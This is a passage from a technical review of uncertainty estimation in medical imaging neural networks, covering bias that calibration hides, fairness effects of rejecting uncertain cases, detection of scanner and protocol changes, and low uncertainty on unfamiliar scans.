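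The experiment shows that estimates with low scatter can still be biased, but these networks had no uncertainty output, so it does not test whether predicted uncertainty would have flagged the bias. At an SNR of 5, a good noise estimate would probably have been high throughout the brain, and it would not have shown that the networks were moving the patch in particular towards healthy values.

### Training a network to be less biased

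Developers can change the balance between bias and noise. *Bias-Reduced Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation in Quantitative MRI* (Mao, Flassbeck and Assländer, 2024) adds 200 different noise samples to each simulated signal during training. The average of the 200 estimates minus the true value gives the bias for that signal. The loss penalises all of the squared bias, but penalises the variance only where it exceeds the Cramér-Rao bound. In the example with w, the bound is 0.05². The network could therefore set w to 1 without penalty, and its estimates for the unusual patient would average 0.60 with a scatter of 0.05.

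In simulations of an MRI method that measures six tissue properties, this loss significantly reduced the overall bias in all six. For most signals, the variance was no greater than the bound. In real brain scans, networks trained with this loss produced maps closer to conventional fits than standard networks did, though large differences remained for one property. Training with this loss cannot correct errors in the simulation, such as a physical effect missing from the signal model.

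A simpler approach is to change the answers the network is trained on. Developers who train on simulations normally use the true values. In *Choice of training label matters*, Epstein, Bray and colleagues (2022) instead fitted each noisy training signal in the conventional way and used the result. A measurement of 0.60 then has 0.60 as its training answer, so training does not pull the network's estimate towards 0.30. Training on fitted values gave less bias but more scatter than training on true values, where the bias changed with the true value and made different tissues look more alike. Epstein and colleagues also propose mixing the two losses. In the example, weighting them equally would make w 0.9 and halve the unusual patient's bias, to −0.03.

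Rot, Dragonu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time, Inline Quantitative MRI Enabled by Scanner-Integrated Machine Learning*, trained a network on fitted values instead of true values and ran it on the scanner's own computer. In simulated tissue, the average size of its bias was 0.034, compared with 0.075 after training on true values and 0.029 for the conventional fit. The network mapped a whole brain in under 10 seconds, while the conventional fit would have taken about two hours.

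However, training on fitted answers would cause a problem for a variance output. Each noisy signal has only one fitted answer, so a network that reproduced the fit perfectly would make no error against its training answers, and its predicted variance would shrink to zero. Developers would have to train the variance on true values or on a separate, better measurement.

Hospitals should also be careful about choosing the network with the lowest uncertainty, because that network may be biased. In the example, the biased network, which underestimates unusual values, correctly predicts an uncertainty of 0.045, while the unbiased network has an error of 0.05.

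### A wrong model of the noise

Unrealistic training signals can bias the estimates for every patient, not only unusual ones. This can happen when simulated signals leave out the upward shift that Rician noise causes in weak signals. Denoising the real signals reduces their scatter but does not remove the shift.

*Realistic noise synthesis reduces bias and improves tissue microstructure estimation* (Karat, Jallais and colleagues, 2026) tested how the noise in simulated training signals affects a method's bias. A method trained with noise that averages to zero was accurate at an SNR of 80, but its bias grew as the SNR fell to 10. Including signals raised by noise in the training data removed most of the bias.

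They repeated the experiment with a small neural network in place of a set of decision trees. The two methods made strongly correlated errors, with similar bias and scatter at each SNR. An ensemble of the two would therefore have shown little disagreement about the biased answers, even though their designs are completely different.

The correction depends on knowing the noise level. When Karat and colleagues deliberately set it 10% or 20% too low, the estimated fibre share became too high, and setting it too high had the opposite effect. The scatter of the errors hardly changed in either case. A constant offset from one scanner would be just as hard to detect from the spread of the estimates.

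### From voxels to organs

Doctors often use a measurement derived from many voxels, such as the volume of a brain structure. An uncertainty map can be misleading for these measurements because errors that look small in each voxel may all be in the same direction and add up. Suppose a structure is roughly a sphere with a radius of 10 mm, and every network in an ensemble places its edge 0.3 mm too far in. The volume is then 8.7% too small, although the networks agree in every voxel. Independent noise, by contrast, can make individual voxels very uncertain but largely cancels out in the volume.

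Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* with networks that produce brain images from incomplete scanner data. They trained ensembles of five to ten networks for each of five designs. They then used a separate program to measure the volumes of brain structures in the reconstructed images, and compared these with the volumes from the complete data.

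All the designs analysed gave biased volumes. The two designs with the best image-quality scores had less variation between networks but more bias than the lower-scoring ones. When bias was measured by how far an image has to be stretched to match the reference, the worst-scoring design had larger distortions (about 6%) than one of the best (about 3%). A design with high image quality can therefore be more or less biased than one with low image quality, depending on the measure. The maps of disagreement between networks did not show the structural bias.

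Measuring the volume separately in each network's image gives a more relevant uncertainty than the voxel map. But the average of those volumes can still be wrong, and Trautmann and colleagues could detect the error only because they had the complete data. The measuring program can also add bias. Its fast mode noticeably changed the estimated volume of the cerebellum.

### What a second scan can test

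Scanning a person twice on the same day tests precision, which is how closely the two results agree. In *Confidence Matters*, Wickremasinghe, Gibogwe and colleagues (2026) did this for heart MRI with 92 healthy volunteers in one group and 20 in another. They measured the ejection fraction of both ventricles and the mass of the left ventricle's muscle. They computed intervals from an ensemble of five networks, from ten altered copies of each scan and from ten runs with dropout.

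The single estimates agreed well between scans, with the left ventricle's ejection fraction typically differing by about three percentage points. The intervals were much less convincing. In the larger group, the 95% interval from one scan contained the average estimate from the other in 26 to 42% of cases with the ensemble, 27 to 58% with altered copies and only 7 to 12% with dropout.

Even perfect 95% intervals would have contained only about 83% of the second estimates in this test, because both scans contain random error. This figure assumes that the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, so the difference between two estimates has √2 times the standard deviation of one. Wickremasinghe and colleagues found that the overlap between the two intervals was more than half of their combined range in fewer than 45% of cases, whereas perfect intervals would give about 64%. The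 measured intervals were therefore too narrow, though by less than a comparison with 95% or 100% would suggest. Dropout gave the narrowest intervals and the worst agreement between them.

The test cannot detect a bias that affects both scans. If the network measured every ejection fraction five points too low, the two estimates would agree just as well. Bias can even improve agreement. In the earlier example, the biased network's repeated estimates have a scatter of 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the unbiased network. A network that always output 0.30 would have perfect agreement.

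### Unequal errors between groups of patients

Subgroup bias would be easier to manage if a network's uncertainty were higher for the groups it serves worse, because a hospital could then send more of those groups' scans to a doctor. This approach, in which the network answers only when it is confident, is called selective prediction.

Lu and colleagues tested this idea on mammograms from 33 clinical sites. They used kappa to measure the network's agreement with radiologists, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives two of their four uncertainty scores for each racial group.

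| Group | Share of cases | Kappa | One minus the highest probability | Variance with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 0.287 | 0.0035 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 0.292 | 0.0039 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.0043 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 0.296 | 0.0035 |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.625 | 0.286 | 0.0037 |

The network performed worst for Hispanic patients, but their uncertainty score based on the highest predicted probability was slightly lower than any other group's. Their dropout variance was the highest, though Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty and race overall.

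Removing the most uncertain quarter of cases raised overall kappa from 0.646 to 0.682. It also widened the average gap between racial groups with all four uncertainty scores, from about 0.04 when 1% of cases were removed to between 0.047 and 0.062. Some of that change could be chance because the smallest groups contained few patients. The gap between types of scanner narrowed from 0.061 to 0.040 with dropout variance but widened with the other three scores. Whether rejection helps a group can therefore depend on the score used, even when overall performance is almost the same.

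*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) explains how rejecting uncertain cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Each case has a margin, which is the network's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer is wrong. Rejecting uncertain cases removes those with margins near zero. A group's accuracy then depends on how many confident right and confident wrong answers remain.

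Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with averages of 1, 0.25 and −0.25, each with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital rejects every case with a confidence below 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy before | Share rejected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 67% | 32% |

The network rejects more cases from the groups it serves worse, as a hospital would want, but rejection still widens the accuracy gaps between groups. Accuracy rises by twelve percentage points in the best-served group and by eight in the middle group. It falls in the worst-served group because most of the confident answers there are wrong.

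Jones and colleagues found mixed results in chest X-rays. Their network was trained to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often drain with a tube. Because many training images with fluid also showed a tube or other device, the network did poorly on patients who had fluid but no device. These patients may most need a diagnosis, since some have not yet been treated. As the network rejected more cases, its overall accuracy improved, but its accuracy for this group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

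In their experiments, training the network to perform about equally well in every group before any rejection largely solved the problem. Rejection then improved accuracy for each group. The training method gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors, so developers need to know which group each training case belongs to.

In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) got less consistent results with the same method. They compared ordinary, group-weighted and balanced training, the last of which uses equal numbers from each group. The tasks were to classify skin lesions, outline brain tumours and estimate cognitive test scores from MRI. The groups were older and younger patients, except in the tumour task, where they were large and small tumours.

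- For skin lesions, rejecting uncertain cases narrowed the overall gap with ordinary training but widened it with balanced training. With group-weighted training, it narrowed the gap for some types of lesion and slightly widened it for others.
- For whole brain tumours, removing uncertain voxels narrowed the gap with ordinary and group-weighted training. Balanced training started with a smaller gap, which then grew.
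- For cognitive scores, rejection narrowed the gap on one of the two tests with ordinary training, widened it on both with balanced training and narrowed it with group-weighted training.

Balancing may have done badly partly because it discarded data, reducing the tumour training set from 198 scans to 60 and the cognitive one from 603 to 326. A hospital that balanced its groups by collecting more scans might get better results.

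Rejecting uncertain cases also changes which patients get an automated answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining can increase existing inequalities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also argues that confidence-based rejection has an unequal effect on small groups, and proposes abstaining only when the data rule out every definite answer. For a patient whose scan is rejected, a prompt reading by a specialist could be better than the network's answer, but a long wait could be worse.

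### Measurements that can reveal bias

To measure bias, a hospital has to compare the network's answers with a more accurate reference. The comparison has to include the kinds of patient for whom the network might be biased.

A phantom can provide known answers, as it did for the commercial aneurysm detector. *Multiparameter Uncertainty Mapping in Quantitative Molecular MRI using a Physics-Structured Variational Autoencoder* used three glass vials with the same known concentration of the amino acid arginine, each at a different acidity. The researchers compared the concentration from a conventional matching method with the known value. They also checked the network's uncertainty against a slow calculation that tries a full grid of possible values. In living tissue, the two sets of intervals overlapped in more than 95% of voxels. But the network and the slow calculation use the same model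 of the physics, so comparing them cannot reveal an error in that model.

Phantoms are most useful for finding faults in the scanner or the signal model. A phantom vial lacks the structure of a brain, so a good result does not guarantee accuracy in patients. A network trained on brains may also fail on a vial for reasons that do not affect patient scans.

Repeated scans can serve as a reference in living tissue if they are combined into a much better measurement. Epstein and colleagues scanned a volunteer's pelvis 16 times, taking 44 seconds per scan. They fitted all the data together in the conventional way and used the result to test estimates from each short scan. In the example with a true value of 0.60, averaging 16 measurements would reduce the noise from 0.05 to 0.0125. The average of the network's 16 separate estimates would be 0.06 below this reference, give or take 0.0025, so one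 patient would be enough to reveal the bias.

A typical patient with a true value of 0.30 would show no difference. This seriously limits tests on healthy volunteers, which Epstein, Mao, Rot and their colleagues all relied on for their real scans. A hospital needs to include some patients with unusual values in its tests, and it should plot the network's errors against the reference values instead of just averaging them.

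The reference must also be much less noisy than the scans under test. Suppose the hospital used a second short scan with noise of 0.05 as its reference. Even an unbiased network would then seem to keep only 80% of the deviation from the average, because the highest reference values tend to be too high by chance.

Averaging scans does not remove every error. Karat and colleagues compared estimates from one scan with estimates from the average of four, and the estimates from the method trained on realistic noise changed least. But noise raises weak signals in the type of scan they used, and that error remains after averaging. A reference that uses a different measurement method, such as a tissue sample, is less likely to share the network's bias.

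For diagnoses, the equivalent is an audit in which experts label a sample of scans from each group. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) shows why indirect checks are not enough. Better overall performance did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups. Features from the network's early layers contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps, so a test of whether the network can recognise race would have wrongly favoured those features.

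Bias audits need many labelled cases. If a network detects 80% of the cases of a disease in each of two patient groups, and the audit includes 100 confirmed cases per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference in detection rate is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 490 cases per group. For a rare disease in a small group, collecting that many could take years.

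Unlabelled scans can reduce the number of labels needed to check a network for bias. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) tested a network that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 without labels. The method uses the labelled images to learn how the network's score and the patient's age relate to the diagnosis, then applies that relationship to the unlabelled images. Its estimate of the difference between women and men in the share of enlarged hearts detected had 60.9% less variance than an estimate from the labelled images alone, about the same reduction as labelling 1,280 images instead of 500. The more precise estimate suggested a possible gap in detection between the sexes, while false alarm rates appeared similar.

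## Detecting a changed scanner, protocol or patient group

A hospital that cannot measure a network's bias may still be able to detect a change in its scans. Researchers call a scan out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, and they expect model uncertainty to rise on such scans. In the study of newborns' brains, dropout uncertainty was, as expected, higher for every older child than for any training scan. Other studies have tested larger and smaller changes, with less consistent results. In some, the uncertainty separated unfamiliar scans from familiar ones but did not show which answers were wrong.

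### Images from another organ or type of scanner

Laves and colleagues took their networks that estimate age from hand images and, as an extreme change, gave them microscope images of breast tissue, for which any age is meaningless. Dropout uncertainty, corrected with a single factor, rose only slightly, while the uncertainty from an ensemble of five networks of the same design rose more. The correction cannot explain dropout's weak response, because it leaves the ranking of the images unchanged. When a program made a milder change, altering the contrast of the hand images, the two methods gave similar results.

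Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*. Their networks use ultrasound images of the carotid artery, in the neck, to identify patients at high risk of a stroke or other cardiovascular event. The researchers trained the networks on 60% of 1,378 carotid images, then tested whether uncertainty could distinguish images in that collection from 780 breast ultrasound images. Uncertainty from dropout had an AUROC of 0.959, and uncertainty from an ensemble of three networks had 0.764.

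The dropout and ensemble methods also used different networks and uncertainty scores, which could account for much of the gap between them. The dropout version added a few trainable layers to a fixed, ready-made network and ran 110 times per image. The ensemble combined three networks of other designs. Its score was the entropy of their average probability, which includes data uncertainty as well as disagreement between the networks.

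In a third test, no method gave a clear warning. Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on 180 CT scans to outline 15 abdominal organs and then gave them MRI scans. They compared a single network, 20 runs with dropout, an ensemble of 20 networks and 20 snapshots from one long training run. During that run, they repeatedly increased the size of the training steps and added random noise so that the network could settle on a different solution each time. The outlines got worse with every method, but none gave high uncertainty. The ensemble and the snapshots were only slightly more uncertain than the other two.

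Networks that label more structures may give more reliable warnings. *VIDS-Seg* (2026), a paper on children's heart ultrasound, describes an earlier evaluation on scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. Networks that only separated lesions from everything else often gave no reliable warning of out-of-distribution scans, while networks that labelled several structures did better. Extra labels don't guarantee a reliable warning, though, since the abdominal networks had 15.

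Uncertainty can even decrease for unfamiliar images. *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging* (2026) tests networks that generate microscope images of cells and functional brain scans. Both kinds of uncertainty fell under the changes it considered, so it treats unusually low values as the warning. A hospital would have to know in advance whether uncertainty would rise or fall, or else flag both unusually high and unusually low values, which would cause more false alarms.

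### An unfamiliar MRI sequence

The clearest success was in prostate radiotherapy on a machine that combines an MRI scanner with a radiation source. Staff need new outlines of the organs at every session, while the patient waits. Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, trained a network on 124 scans of 22 patients to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum. They ran it 50 times on each scan with dropout, then averaged the part of the entropy due to model uncertainty over the scan.

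This average completely separated 65 test scans of 10 other patients from scans of 10 healthy volunteers made with a different MRI sequence. The warning was useful because the organ outlines were much worse on the volunteers' scans, where the average Dice index fell from 0.857 to 0.646 for the prostate, from 0.948 to 0.783 for the bladder and from 0.866 to 0.637 for the rectum.

The two sets differed in image contrast, because of the sequence, and in anatomy. The volunteers had healthy prostates. The patients followed a drinking schedule before treatment, so they had larger bladders, and their rectums varied less in size. Van Lente and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the rise came from the sequence alone. They also tested only one unfamiliar set.

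Ten volunteers are also too few to establish a detection rate. A method that detects only 74% of such scans would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. A hospital would have to set a threshold and then test it on new scans. It could catch this mistake without a network by reading the sequence settings from the scan's file header.

Radiotherapy planning normally requires a CT scan, which shows how strongly tissue absorbs radiation. Some networks instead produce a synthetic CT from an MRI scan. When such networks were tested on MRI sequences missing from their training data, they produced inaccurate images. Dropout uncertainty identified the inaccurate regions and increased as the test scans differed more from the training scans.

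Finding the bad regions of an image is not enough to identify which patients are at risk. *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy* reviews a related task, in which networks convert the lower-quality CT from a treatment machine into a standard one. Several studies have linked uncertainty to errors in the image or the radiation dose, but the review finds only limited evidence that uncertainty can identify the patients with clinically relevant errors, partly because few studies define in advance what counts as a failure.

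### A changed sampling pattern

A protocol can also change which data the scanner collects. An MRI scanner records the spatial frequencies in an image, and a fast scan skips most of them. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* tests a network that reconstructs brain images from a sixth of the usual data. The training scans always included the central 5.3% of the frequencies. When the researchers changed this share to 16% or 3%, keeping the total amount of data the same, both the errors and the predicted uncertainty rose. The method uses quantile outputs, which measure data uncertainty, so the result shows that such a measure can respond to an acquisition shift too.

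An artificial bright lesion inserted into the images also raised the uncertainty markedly around it. This is weaker evidence that the uncertainty responds to unfamiliar content, because the network computes each half of its interval by multiplying a learned fraction by the pixel's brightness. If a lesion is twice as bright as the surrounding tissue, its interval will be twice as wide even if the learned fraction stays the same. A dark lesion would have been a better test.

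### From simulated signals to real scans

Networks that measure tissue properties often train on simulations, so every real scan is a change from their training data. Casali and colleagues trained their ensembles on 200,000 simulated signals and applied them to scans of 54 mouse brains. The model for each signal is

S(b) / S₀ = f exp(−bD*) + (1 − f) exp(−bD)

where D is the diffusion coefficient of the tissue, f is the share of the signal from blood moving through capillaries, and D* describes how fast that blood moves. The table gives the model uncertainty as a percentage of each quantity's range in training. The simulated figures cover signal-to-noise ratios from 25 to 100.

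| Quantity | Single bell curve, simulated | Single bell curve, mice | Mixture of bell curves, simulated | Mixture of bell curves, mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9–1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3 |
| f | 1.2–1.8 | 3.0 | 0.5–1.2 | 0.7 |
| D* | 2.3–3.5 | 6.6 | 1.2–2.0 | 2.3 |

When the networks output a single bell curve, model uncertainty roughly doubled for f and D* but did not rise for D. When they output a mixture, it rose only slightly for D* and stayed within the simulated range for f. Whether model uncertainty served as a warning therefore depended on the quantity and the type of output.

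Casali and colleagues suggest that the simulations lacked features of real scans, such as artefacts and the effects of Alzheimer's disease, for which some of the mice carried a mutation. Another possible cause is that the mice had very little blood signal. The effect of D* on the total signal is proportional to f, which averaged about 20% in the simulated test. The networks estimated f at 1.4% to 2.2% in the mice, which would make the signal 9 to 14 times less sensitive to D*, so uncertainty about D* could rise even if the simulations were perfectly realistic. Data uncertainty for D* also rose, from at most 21% of the range in simulations to 31% or 36% in mice. A fairer comparison would use simulated signals with the same low f.

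### A new hospital or patient group

Sarafi and colleagues also tested their networks on 87 carotid images from a hospital in Athens. Uncertainty separated these from images in the training collection with an AUROC of 0.793 for dropout and 0.787 for the ensemble. The ensemble detected the new hospital's carotid images slightly better than it detected breast images. The patients also differed, with 77% of the Athens images showing high-risk cases, compared with 27% in the training collection.

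In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), a change of patients raised model uncertainty and left data uncertainty almost unchanged, as it should. The network forecasts two clinical scores and the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Its inputs include clinical scores, so the result is not purely about images. On 300 patients from another research collection, model uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high as on the original patients, while data uncertainty was 0.98 to 1.09 times as high. The researchers had to fill in some missing scores with averages, which they think reduced the rise in model uncertainty.

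A hospital cannot work out how many scans it could flag from a rise in average uncertainty alone, because the answer also depends on how much uncertainty varies between patients. Suppose the average rises by 23% after a change of scanner. The AUROC for detecting a scan from the new scanner is about 0.95 if the standard deviation between patients is 10% of the original average, but only about 0.63 if it is 50%. Both figures assume that uncertainty is normally distributed, with the same spread before and after the change.

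The 23% rise in the example comes from Shet, Liang and Zhang's *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026). They trained three networks to outline brain tumours on MRI and tested them on 271 other patients. To imitate changes of scanner, they added noise, blur and uneven brightness to the test scans and altered their contrast. The strongest uneven brightness reduced a single network's average Dice index only from 0.900 to 0.882. The network's predicted uncertainty rose by about 5%, but its calibration error rose by about 25%. Disagreement between the three networks rose by 23%, and by 31% with the strongest blur.

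The contrast between 5% and 23% somewhat overstates how much more sensitive the ensemble was than the single network, because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance. A 23% rise in variance is only an 11% rise in standard deviation, and the 31% rise for blur is only a 14% rise. The ensemble was still more sensitive, but Shet and colleagues don't report an AUROC for separating altered scans from the originals.

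Both this study and the one by Javanbakhat and colleagues averaged uncertainty over an area that included the true outline of the tumour or organ. Researchers do this to exclude the background, where uncertainty is low. A hospital does not have the true outline, so it would have to use the network's own, which leaves out anything the network missed. On the official test scans for the tumour task, the networks typically failed by missing small separate lesions. Shet and colleagues could not check whether uncertainty would have flagged the patients whose lesions were missed.

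### Dropout, ensembles and single-run methods

Neither dropout nor ensembles responded more strongly in every study that compared them. Besides switching from CT to MRI, Javanbakhat and colleagues blurred and rotated MRI scans of the hippocampus and blanked out patches of kidney CT scans.

| Study | Training images | Change | More sensitive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laves and colleagues | Hands | Breast tissue | Ensemble |
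| Laves and colleagues | Hands | Altered contrast | About equal |
| Sarafi and colleagues | Carotid ultrasound | Breast ultrasound | Dropout |
| Sarafi and colleagues | Carotid ultrasound | New hospital | About equal |
| Javanbakhat and colleagues | Brain MRI | Blur or rotation | Dropout |
| Javanbakhat and colleagues | Abdominal CT | MRI | Ensemble, slightly |
| Javanbakhat and colleagues | Kidney CT | Missing patches | Ensemble |

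Javanbakhat and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the kind of change, but their dropout settings could also explain the results. They switched off 20% of the units for the brain scans but only 5% for the abdominal and kidney scans, to avoid making the outlines worse. They note that switching off more units makes the runs differ more. Dropout may have done well on blur and rotation because of the higher setting, so a hospital can't assume it suits those changes in general. With missing patches, dropout gave even less uncertainty than the single network.

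The snapshots were the most consistent of the four methods and gave high uncertainty for blur, rotation and missing patches. They were somewhat less accurate than the ensemble on familiar scans, with an average Dice index of 0.83 versus 0.88 for abdominal organs and 0.91 versus 0.93 for kidneys.

*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) studies networks that predict how a CT scan would look after an injection of contrast agent. Dropout did well at detecting unfamiliar scans, which in this test came from patients with stents. The paper recommends dropout as the default because it also indicated where the synthetic images were wrong, and because it needs no retraining if the network already contains dropout. Methods that required no retraining performed at least as well as those that required it.

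Many methods for detecting unfamiliar images need only a finished classifier and one run. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 methods that require no retraining in *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark built from 14 datasets. It covers microscope images of tumours, video of gallbladder surgery and brain scans. For the brain scans, they trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on one type of MRI. The test images range from small changes to very large ones:

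- the same type of MRI from a Siemens scanner model that they had left out of the training data
- another type of MRI
- MRI of people with strokes or brain tumours, and CT scans from the same collection as the training data
- MRI of hearts and abdomens

Methods that rank highly on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images, so a developer who chooses one from a general benchmark may get a poor detector. Gutbrod and colleagues also describe an earlier medical contest in which performance varied widely between types of anomaly and no method was reliable enough for immediate clinical use.

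### Recognising a different scan or a wrong answer

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a scan from a new scanner if the network already knows the patient's condition. A widely used benchmark for everyday photographs counts comparable images as familiar, on the grounds that a good network should handle them. Gutbrod and colleagues argue for testing the ability to handle such changes separately from the ability to detect them. They think detection can be more useful in medical imaging, because networks there often have too little training data to handle a new scanner.

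The two aims can lead to flagging very different scans. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 800 from its old scanner and 200 from a new one, and the network is wrong on 5% of those from the old scanner. An alarm that flags every scan from the new scanner and no others has an AUROC of 1 for detecting the change. The table shows how well the same alarm would detect wrong answers.

| Error rate on the new scanner | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | AUROC for wrong answers |
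|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 20 of 60 | 180 of 940 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 100 of 140 | 100 of 860 | 0.80 |

If the network performs well on images from the new scanner, the alarm is no better than chance at finding errors. It becomes useful for finding them only when the new scanner causes many errors. Conversely, in the 10% case, an ideal error detector would flag 20 scans from the new scanner and 40 from the old one, so its AUROC for detecting the new scanner would be only 0.53.

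In the carotid study, uncertainty also separated the Athens images from the training collection, with an AUROC of 0.79, but was little help in finding wrong answers among them. The AUROC for errors was 0.547 with dropout and 0.445 with the ensemble, and with only 87 images, neither is clearly different from chance. On familiar images, the ensemble's AUROC for errors had been 0.751.

The networks were also poor at the task. On familiar images, the AUROC for telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones was 0.595 with dropout and 0.649 with the ensemble. In Athens, the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.467, but the dropout version's rose slightly to 0.626, although Sarafi and colleagues write that performance dropped there. The rise in uncertainty therefore accompanied a loss of performance only in the ensemble.

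Uncertainty can also still detect errors when the data change. Maganti applied the network that outlines blood vessels in the retina to two other collections of photographs. Its Dice index fell by six to seven percentage points, but the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 in one collection and 0.835 in the other. Shet and colleagues saw a similarly small drop on their altered brain scans, from about 0.87 to 0.86. Because the AUROC fell slightly on both new collections, Maganti's conclusion that uncertainty is most reliable on unfamiliar data goes too far. The AUROC also measures only how well uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above correct ones. If the network makes more errors overall, more of them will remain after a reviewer checks a fixed share of the pixels.

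A method that responds strongly to unfamiliar images may be worse at finding errors in familiar ones. Laves and colleagues' ensemble was more sensitive to breast tissue than dropout was. But when they used it to reject uncertain age estimates for ordinary hand images, the average error rose at first, whereas with dropout it fell steadily.

Separation of familiar from unfamiliar scans is easier to test than error detection, because researchers only need to know which collection each scan came from. To test error detection, they also need correct answers for the unfamiliar scans. Van Lente and colleagues had outlines for their volunteers, but they used only the familiar scans to test whether uncertainty could find wrong pixels.

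### The fetal ultrasound experiment

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection in Fetal Ultrasound* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the two aims. The clinical task was to identify which of four standard views an image shows: the fetus's abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. Developers would normally use the uncertainty of the network that performs this task. Wong and colleagues asked whether a network trained for a different task would give a better warning.

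They used 8,963 images from one private collection, each with a file header that records how and when staff made it. This let them train networks for four tasks on the same images:

- the view of the fetus
- the scanner, one of three models made by GE
- the type of image, such as a single picture, several pictures side by side or a colour map of blood flow
- the mother's body mass index, in four groups

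For each task they tried eight ways of computing uncertainty. Two used the entropy of the network's probabilities, with and without recalibration. Two added an output that predicts either the network's loss or its chance of being wrong. Two measured how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The other two were dropout and a form of ensemble that needs less computation, in which one network has several final parts. They trained each combination of task and method from five random starts, which gave 160 classifiers, all of the same basic design.

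The test of changes in image quality used the same four views from two other collections. One came from another site with similarly advanced scanners, and the other came from African clinics with simpler scanners and poorer images. The view classifiers were less accurate on images from the other site and even less accurate on the African images, so both collections warranted a warning.

Uncertainty separated the African images from the training collection better than it separated images from the other advanced site. With almost every method, the networks trained to recognise the scanner detected both changes best, ahead of those trained on the clinical task. Wong and colleagues explain that recognising a scanner depends on texture and noise, which change with the equipment. A network that recognises the fetus's brain needs those details less, and may work better if it ignores them.

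The networks ranked differently when Wong and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar anatomy, using images of other parts of the fetus. The networks trained to recognise views were the best detectors by a wide margin on images from the original collection, but the scanner networks were slightly better on images from the other advanced site, perhaps because staff there had used different probes or settings for some of the images.

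Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the view classifier should give no answer. They gradually rejected more images and recorded the accuracy on the rest. The answers always came from the view classifier, so only the source of the uncertainty changed. On both collections with changed image quality, the scanner networks' uncertainty generally gave worse results than the view networks' uncertainty.

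This makes sense if many of the unusual images were still easy to read. A scanner network may be very uncertain about a sharp brain image from an unknown machine, even though the view is obvious. It may be confident about an image from a familiar machine in which the brain is only half visible. Rejecting images by the network's uncertainty would then remove the readable image and keep the difficult one.

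All the networks were trained on images from one collection and three scanner models, and the members of the low-compute ensemble share most of their parts, so the results may not apply to separately trained networks. But the pattern held across very different ways of computing uncertainty, which suggests that what a network has learned to recognise can matter as much as the method. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score by how well it detects changed images if a hospital wants to know when to retrain a network, or by the accuracy of the network's answers on the remaining cases if it wants to send doubtful ones to a doctor.

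## Why uncertainty can stay low when the answer is wrong

A silent failure is a wrong answer that a network gives with low predicted uncertainty. One cause is bias that calibration hides. Other causes arise when a scan differs from the training data, because the network bases both its estimate and its uncertainty on what it learned from that data. A check that exposes one cause can miss another.

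### Uncertainty outside the training range

Training adjusts a variance output only for inputs that resemble the training data. Anywhere else, the output depends on how the network's formula happens to continue. Suppose a network measures a tissue property on MRI, and its darker training scans were noisier. It has learned to give a σ of 0.05 at a brightness of 1.0 and 0.04 at 1.2, which is a fifth less for each rise of 0.2. No training scan was brighter than 1.2. If a new scanner produces images with a brightness of 2.0 and the trend continues, the predicted uncertainty is

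0.05 × 0.8⁵ = 0.016

This uncertainty is less than half the lowest value in training, even though the training data did not include this kind of scan. Another network with the same training errors might have given a high uncertainty, because nothing in the training favoured either result.

Classifiers have a similar problem. To choose between disease and no disease, a network computes a score s and converts it to a probability of disease, 1 / (1 + e^−s). Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose output is either zero or proportional to their input. The score therefore tends to grow linearly far from the training data. A score of 1 gives a probability of 73%. If unusual brightness pushes the score to 5, the probability becomes 99.3%, whatever the lungs or brain in the image look like. *Not Just How Much, But Where* warns that such overconfidence can make uncertainty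 scores less reliable for detecting unfamiliar images.

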